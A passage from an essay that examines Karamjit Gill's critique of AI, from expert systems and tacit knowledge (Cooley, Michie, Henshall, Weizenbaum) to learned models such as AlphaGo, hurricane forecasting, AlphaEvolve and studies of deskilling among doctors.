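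Cooley's examples are better than his definition. A numerically controlled lathe follows a coded list of movements. Usually a programmer writes the list in symbolic commands for points, lines and surfaces, leaving the machinist little to do. In a method developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1970s, the machinist watches the workpiece and cutting tool on a screen and moves the tool with a crank or joystick. The computer turns those movements into the program, so the machinist does the whole job without having to describe it in symbols. Cooley says large companies ignored the method for political reasons, though he gives no figures on what it would have cost.

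The lathe is an awkward example for Gill because once the computer has recorded the machinist's movements, it can repeat them without the machinist. The method protects skill only while the firm keeps needing new parts and asks machinists to program them.

Howard Rosenbrock, a control engineer in Manchester, took a similar approach to intellectual work. He rejected systems that would reduce a designer's knowledge to a series of simple choices. His program drew displays from which an engineer could judge how stable a control system was, how fast it responded and how badly disturbances would affect it. If the result was unsatisfactory, the engineer decided what to change, guided by the shape of the display.

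Cooley applied the idea to expert systems at the Greater London Enterprise Board, which was developing one for family doctors. The system had a core of rules for the facts of the subject. The designers left intuition, imagination and tacit knowledge out of the core because they thought these "cannot or should not" become rules. The program was to show its assumptions and offer several treatments, so that doctor and patient would have to discuss them.

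Gill usually argues that knowledge-based systems cannot capture tacit knowledge, but his programme depends mostly on the claim that they should not replace human judgement. A program that captured a doctor's intuition would refute the first claim but not the second, because a patient may still want a say in the treatment.

The largest trial of the approach was in manufacturing. Nine partners in three countries received £3.8 million from the European Community over three years to build a computer-integrated factory system around workers' skill. Stapleton and colleagues report that on-time deliveries rose from 31 to 86 per cent, the time needed to make an order roughly halved, and unfinished work fell by 45 per cent, but that few manufacturers copied the system. The results show that a factory can keep its skilled workers in charge and still perform well. It is unclear how much of the gain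 came from human-centred design, since a firm that delivers only 31 per cent of its orders on time could probably improve in several ways.

### Michie's clones

In *Knowledge, Learning and Machine Intelligence*, Michie (1993), one of the founders of British AI research, agrees with the critics that experts mostly cannot describe their tacit skills, and accepts that these skills tend to dominate when people control something in real time. But he argues that a program can learn from what experts do. Michie and his collaborators applied this idea to flying, using a flight simulator.

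Typically, the computer repeatedly records the instrument readings and the pilot's response. For each control, a learning program finds the question about the readings whose answer best predicts the response, sorts the records by that answer, and then repeats the search within each group. The result is a tree of questions that anyone can read as if-then rules and that can fly the aircraft.

The program can score a question by how much it reduces uncertainty. If the pilot pulls back on the stick in a share *p* of the records, the uncertainty in bits is

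*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

In an invented example, the pilot pulls back in five of ten records, so the uncertainty, *H*, is 1 bit. The question "Is the aircraft descending faster than 500 feet a minute?" splits the records into two groups of five. The pilot pulls back in four records in the first group and one in the second. Each group then has an uncertainty of about 0.72 bits, so the question reduces the uncertainty by about 0.28 bits. The program keeps whichever question reduces the uncertainty most.

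Michie calls the finished models "clones" and writes that they are more transparent and more dependable in operation than the experts they imitate. This seriously weakens the simplest argument against expert systems, that what experts cannot state cannot be put into rules, because Michie got the rules without asking the experts anything. Likewise, a moisture sensor and a few hundred of the surveyor's verdicts might be enough to recover her standard for wet plaster, provided the sensor picks up whatever her fingers do.

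Gill's best reply would be that somebody had already decided what to record and what the pilot was trying to do. On a set flight, the instruments show nearly everything that matters, and anyone can see whether the landing succeeded. A clone, which copies the pilot's control movements, does not decide whether the weather is fit for flying. Nurses and foresters often have to work out what is relevant, and may disagree about what a good result would be. Researchers also found that many clones failed when conditions differed slightly from those in the recordings.

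I think this reply succeeds, but it concedes a lot by making the limits of formalisation depend on the job and on what people can record about it. Gill would then need to show, for each kind of work, that the records leave out something essential.

### The Salford study

Anthony Henshall took a more sociological approach in his University of Salford doctoral thesis, *An Investigation into the possibility of using Sociological Research Methodologies* (1995). He asked whether any method could make "at least some" tacit knowledge explicit. He wanted to use this knowledge both to write a system's rules and to predict how people would use the system. After a pilot study at a housing association, he did his main fieldwork in the maternity units of two hospitals.

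Henshall reported five methods, although the last is really a claim that knowledge acquisition is itself a form of sociological research. The other four were:

- working out the assumptions behind the way an organisation already runs
- looking for contradictions where two groups with different tacit knowledge meet
- analysing the anecdotes people tell about their work, to learn where they think their job ends and which tasks they consider critical
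- letting staff try a mock-up of a database and noting what their reactions reveal

These methods suit a knowledge engineer who has already found that direct questions fail. They also refute the view that tacit knowledge can never become explicit. Defenders of Gill can answer that Henshall mostly uncovered assumptions about how staff organise and rank their work, which are different from a midwife's feel for how a labour is going. Under Ennals's distinction, much of what Henshall found would count as implicit, not tacit. This answer is reasonable, but the thesis could become impossible to refute if critics reclassify as "implicit" whatever a researcher manages to write down.

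Evidence from the hospitals also gave some support to Gill's critique. Although the two units did similar work, Henshall traced differences between their antenatal clinics to different tacit assumptions. One clinic organised its work around tasks, so a program built on its habits might have suited the other badly. Henshall also analysed separately how doctors and midwives within the units approached testing for Down's syndrome. An engineer who wanted a single set of rules for such a test might first have to decide whose view of it to use, which cannot be settled by any method of elicitation.

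## Gill's critique of data-driven AI and the challenge from machines that learn

Michie's flying clones were an early example of data-driven AI, in which a system learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. In the 2010s this became the leading approach to AI. Karamjit Gill responded in his editorials for *AI & Society*, most fully in "From judgment to calculation" (2019). He relied largely on ideas from the 1970s and 1980s, especially Joseph Weizenbaum's contrast between judgement and calculation.

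### What Weizenbaum meant

In the 1960s Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out words a person typed and turning them into questions. He wanted to make people more aware of what computers could not do. But according to Gill, psychiatrists were enthusiastic, because a computer might handle several hundred patients an hour. Using a computer this way made sense to anyone who already thought of a therapist as someone who processes information and applies decision rules.

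According to *The Limits of Computation*, which looks back at ELIZA to make sense of ChatGPT, Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* starts from this experience and from the conviction that human thought is more than logic. Weizenbaum argued that computers cannot know some of what people know, and that people should keep certain decisions for themselves even if a computer could make them. Better machines might refute the first claim but not the second, because it is about what people should hand over.

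Gill's 2019 editorial lists five "assumptions" that Weizenbaum found behind the faith in computation, but most of them are Weizenbaum's objections to it. The actual assumptions are that computers can come to know what humans know, and that "information structures" can hold all of that knowledge. Weizenbaum objected that some knowledge is bodily, and that people learn some things only because other people have treated them as human beings. He also argued that every symbolic representation loses information that is essential for some human purpose. That is probably true, but a program that forecasts rain needs only the information relevant to that task.

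### From data to action

In the opening pages of the editorial, Gill gives his own view of how experienced doctors, engineers and craftspeople work. He says they turn raw data into information, then use skill and experience to turn that information into knowledge. Before acting, they draw on wisdom to judge whether the data are accurate, relevant and acceptable.

In an invented example, a coastal forecaster receives a pressure reading from a buoy (data). Earlier readings show that the pressure has dropped quickly since noon (information), and she recognises the start of a storm (knowledge). She also remembers that this buoy reads low in heavy seas, and that fishing crews ignored the last warning because the one before it was false (wisdom). She rings the harbour master (action). If he reports calm water, she goes back and questions the buoy's reading.

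Cooley had drawn almost the same sequence in 1987. His diagram, which Satinder Gill reprints, has calculation at the data end and judgement at the other. Karamjit Gill emphasises the feedback loops and the chance for people to step in at any stage. He contrasts this with the "computational model", in which a computer works out the judgement directly from the data. He calls it a fallacy to think that abundant data and fast processors will let machines surpass human cognition. He says judgement means finding "a coherence among often conflicting and yet creative possibilities", and that nobody can reduce this to calculation.

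But computers can calculate coherence. In the late 1980s the philosopher Paul Thagard wrote a program called ECHO that chose between rival scientific theories. It gave each pair of related statements a weight, positive if they supported each other and negative if they conflicted. It then looked for the set of statements that would make the following total as large as possible:

*W* = Σ |*w*ᵢⱼ|, summed over the satisfied pairs

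The program satisfies a positive pair by accepting both statements or rejecting both, and a negative pair by accepting only one. Scientists may not think like this, but once a computer has the weights, it can find a coherent answer among conflicting ones. Gill therefore has to explain why nobody could supply the weights.

Delacroix (2026), in *In-Between Spaces*, describes a case that supports Gill's critique. A family doctor with two minutes left in a consultation hears a patient say something odd about her husband and notices a small bruise. A note in the record might protect the patient, but it might also endanger her or lead to her children being taken into care. Delacroix argues that no further fact would settle what to write, because the doctor's duties to the patient conflict. A probability would make this conflict look like a gap in the doctor's knowledge.

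This is a better argument than Gill's own, though it doesn't show that a machine must get the case wrong. A program could flag the remark and leave the question open. The case does show that somebody has to decide which harms matter most, however much data they have.

### Gill's editorials from 2016 to 2025

Gill's worries grew as the technology spread. In February 2016, he asked in *Artificial super intelligence* (Gill, 2016) which tasks people should not give to machines, such as turning off a life-support system. He mentioned neural networks but still described the AI machine as reasoning by logical and probabilistic rules. A month later AlphaGo, a program that had learned to play the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol.

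In *Prediction paradigm*, Gill (2020) wrote that the challenge of the 1980s, "judgment to calculation", had become one of "Human to Calculation". Following Shoshana Zuboff, he argued that technology companies had gone from automating work to predicting and steering people's behaviour and emotions for profit. He also described how a biased prediction can confirm itself. If a program sends more police to one district, they will make more arrests there, and when the program learns from those arrests, its prediction will appear correct. This is a strong objection to learning from records, but it does not concern tacit knowledge.

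The same editorial includes the claim that the prediction paradigm could neither predict COVID-19 nor help to diagnose it. Early evidence supported the claim about diagnosis. In 2021, Michael Roberts and colleagues reviewed 62 studies that applied machine learning to chest scans and found none of the systems fit for clinical use. But these were early systems developed in an emergency, so their failure is poor evidence that the approach can never help with diagnosis.

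Gill (2022), in *Machine learning*, objected to attempts to build ethical machines because human values vary with culture and context and do not fit the machine's logic. ChatGPT and other large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, then appeared. Gill (2023), in *Seeing beyond the lens of Platonic Embodiment*, called them a Faustian bargain in which people give up their souls for delightful services. Gill (2024), in *Machine theology or artificial sainthood!*, wrote that the danger was now turning the whole person, "outer-inner", into data. He relied there on Mihai Nadin, who holds that a machine may win at chess but people created the game, and that such systems mimic creativity and meaning without having either.

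*A tribute to Richard Ennals*, Gill's editorial of early 2025, mostly reports Ennals's views. It repeats that computers can represent explicit knowledge but that tacit knowledge "presents major problems". So although Gill's moral concern had widened from the loss of judgement to the loss of the human, the explanation of machines' limits in his journal was still one that suited expert systems.

### Learning without stated rules

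The simplest argument against expert systems was that engineers cannot write rules for a skill that experts cannot put into words. A learning system doesn't need engineers to write those rules.

Take the surveyor who finds the causes of damp. For each wall, somebody records the meter reading *m* on a scale from 0 to 1, whether the plaster contains salts (*s* = 1 or 0), and her verdict (*y* = 1 for wet, 0 for dry). A simple program estimates the chance that she will call a wall wet:

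*p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where *z* = *am* + *bs* + *c*

The program starts with *a*, *b* and *c* at zero, which makes *p* equal to 0.5 for every wall. After each verdict it subtracts (*p* − *y*)*m* from *a*, (*p* − *y*)*s* from *b* and *p* − *y* from *c*. Each change moves its estimate closer to what she said.

Suppose the first wall reads 0.8 and has salts, and she calls it dry. The second also reads 0.8 but has no salts, and she calls it wet. The program now gives a wall that reads 0.8 a 45 per cent chance of being wet if it has salts and 58 per cent if it has none. After two examples it has begun to discount high readings on salty walls, though nobody gave it a rule about salts. A modern neural network adjusts billions of numbers in much the same way.

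This is awkward for Gill's Swedish allies, because they too think that people learn a practice from examples and correction. Johannessen's argument that rules cannot fully guide a practice therefore gives no reason to expect this kind of training to fail.

The problem of rule-following still arises in another form. Wittgenstein's pupil went wrong after 1000 because his examples fitted more than one way of going on, and a machine's examples do too. If the surveyor's program meets a kind of plaster that nobody recorded, its answer may be very different from hers. Most human learners go on in the same way because they have similar bodies and upbringings, which a machine lacks. This is a reason to test the machine on new cases, but it doesn't show that the machine will fail them.

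Peter Broedner, one of the contributors Gill summarises in 2019, maintains that a computer works solely through algorithms that people designed from propositional knowledge about its field. On this view, all the intelligence belongs to the programmer. That is hard to believe of AlphaGo, whose programmers could not have beaten Lee Sedol. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025) distinguishes knowledge shared by humans and machines, knowledge only humans have, and knowledge only machines have. Its example of machine-only knowledge is AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee, which surprised him and the commentators and turned out to be exceptionally strong.

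In the same study, four chess grandmasters tried to learn new ideas from AlphaZero, a related program that had learned by playing against itself. They studied positions and the moves it chose in them, and afterwards did better on similar positions. The sample was small, but the players seem to have learned from the machine as Göranzon thought people learn from a master, through well-chosen examples.

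### Fast rules, the body or society?

Massimo Negrotti raised a different difficulty in the 2019 volume. Hubert Dreyfus had argued that people begin with rules and later stop relying on them. *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) describes the model Dreyfus developed with his brother Stuart. In this model, a novice nurse works through a checklist. With experience she notices patterns, then chooses a plan, then sees at once what matters in a situation, and finally acts without deliberating. Dreyfus concluded that a program of rules could not reproduce expertise.

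In Gill's summary, Negrotti replies that this model never explains what intuition is. The brain may be applying rules too fast for the expert to notice. The expert's private rules must broadly agree with the ones she learned, or her decisions would fail. Negrotti adds that nobody has intuition in a field without first learning its rules.

The regress of interpretations does not rule this out, because a brain process, like a pocket calculator, can run without interpreting anything. But Negrotti's last point is wrong, since children speak their first language fluently before anyone teaches them grammar. Neural networks suggest that intuition could instead be a trained response that contains no stored rules. If so, Dreyfus may have been right that experts do not follow rules but wrong to infer that a computer could not match them. The psychologist Fernand Gobet also thinks Dreyfus left too much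 out. In Gobet's account, experts recognise patterns quickly and then search ahead selectively, which is roughly how AlphaGo chose its moves.

Dreyfus and the sociologist Harry Collins agreed that computers lacked something but argued for years about what it was. Dreyfus thought it was a body, because people acquire skill through physical practice, while Collins thought it was membership of a society. Collins thinks a person can master the concepts of a practice by talking with its members, without ever doing the work, and calls this interactional expertise. He tried this himself with gravitational-wave physicists. When he and a physicist answered the same written questions, most of the physicists who judged the answers could not tell which were his.

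Language models are stronger evidence against Dreyfus than against Collins, because they have no human body but discuss most human activities fluently. Collins can accept that language carries much tacit knowledge and still object, as he did to deep learning in 2018, that the machines are not truly embedded in society. A model learns from what people have written, and nobody brought it up or held it to a promise. This difference may be important, but it counts as an argument about performance only if it can be used to predict a task that the model will fail.

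### Forecasting hurricanes

Weather forecasting is a fair test of the claim about performance, because Maja-Lisa Perby's forecasters were among the best Swedish examples of skilled judgement and because forecasts can soon be checked against the actual weather. Traditional computer models calculate the weather from the laws of physics. A learned model instead adjusts its numbers during training until it can predict each recorded state of the atmosphere from earlier ones. To forecast several days ahead, it uses its own predictions as the starting point for later ones. The version of Google DeepMind's hurricane model presented in 2025 also learned from records of nearly 5,000 past storms.

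The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. In tests published by Google DeepMind, the company's model predicted storm paths more accurately than the leading physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions.

In the 2025 Atlantic season, the model also predicted storm paths more accurately than the center's official forecasts, which come from experienced forecasters who can consult many models, including AI. In Gill's terms, the computed answer was more accurate than the expert's judgement, even though the expert had the computer's help.

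The result covers only one season, and a storm's path is easier to score than a nurse's care. Even so, it contradicts what Gill said in 2019 about data and processing speed, because machines with enough of both have outdone skilled forecasters at a central part of their work.

Somebody still has to decide what to do about the forecast. Meteorologists use a simple rule that a town should act when the probability of a hit, *p*, is greater than *C*/*L*, where *C* is the cost of protecting the town and *L* is the cost of an unprotected hit. If evacuation cost $20 million and an unprotected hit cost $400 million, for example, the town should evacuate when *p* is above 5 per cent. A better model improves the estimate of *p*, but it doesn't determine how to count a death, or how many people will ignore the next warning if this one proves false. Gill's forecaster, with her memory of the fishing crews,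 can still help with these questions. But a computer could also learn to estimate how crews respond to false alarms, so her distinctive contribution is mostly to the question of what the town should value.

### New mathematics

Nadin's claim that machines only mimic creativity has also become harder to defend. In 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and an automatic test selects the highest-scoring versions. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square grids of numbers) with complex entries in 48 multiplications, where a well-known method from 1969 needs 49. A defender of Nadin could argue that real creativity requires experience or purpose, but a machine could then produce original and useful work without being creative in that sense.

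But AlphaEvolve depends on people to supply the test. This is easy for matrix multiplication, because a computer can count the multiplications and check the answer. Nobody has such a test for the note Delacroix's doctor has to write, because people would first have to agree on which harms matter most.

Choosing the test is close to what Gill means by judgement. But the need for a test is a limit of this way of searching, while Gill claims that no calculation of any kind could exercise judgement.

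### Understanding, responsibility and lost skill

None of these results shows that a machine understands storms or mathematics. Gill can still believe that it doesn't, but he cannot use its lack of understanding to predict that it will perform badly. The tacit knowledge argument can even help those who defend such machines. Gill's 2024 editorial describes an article on "epistemic double standards", which points out that highly trained experts often make judgements they cannot explain. If people may trust such experts, there must be some further reason to demand that every AI system explain itself.

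Responsibility is a better reason. A doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis can still answer for it, apologise and lose her licence. Rousse and Scapini argue that as AI takes over producing professional work, experts will become "orchestrators" who guide, check and vouch for that work, sometimes without being able to do it themselves. This reason fits Weizenbaum's claim about what people should hand over to machines, and it doesn't depend on any limit to what machines can do. But someone who signs off work she cannot assess is responsible in name only, so keeping a human in charge means little unless that person has the skill to notice when something is wrong.

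That skill may be disappearing. One of the two writers watched his eight-year-old daughter make a song with AI in an afternoon and put it on Spotify within hours. She learned something about directing the tools, but not what a songwriter learns over years. Rousse and Scapini fear that firms will use AI for the junior work through which people have always acquired judgement. Delacroix worries about smaller losses. When AI drafts the clinical note, it may remove a doctor's hesitation, which gives the doctor less reason to mention the case to a colleague in the corridor. In a late paper summarised by Satinder Gill (2023, in *AI & society, knowledge, culture and communication*), Göranzon also asked whether people can go on trusting instincts they gained from experience when they work beside a machine whose output appears certain.

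These are arguments and anecdotes, like much of the evidence from the 1980s. *On professional skill in the age of digital technology*, which comes from the Swedish tradition, calls for new case studies. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, came closer to a direct test. Doctors at four Polish centres had begun to use AI that points out possible growths during bowel examinations. In examinations done without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent afterwards.

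The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. It is still stronger evidence for what Göranzon reported in 1983 than his own case studies were. Patients may be better off overall if the AI finds more growths than the doctors miss without it. But the system may be weakening the skill that a hospital depends on if it needs those doctors to catch the system's mistakes or to carry on when it breaks down.
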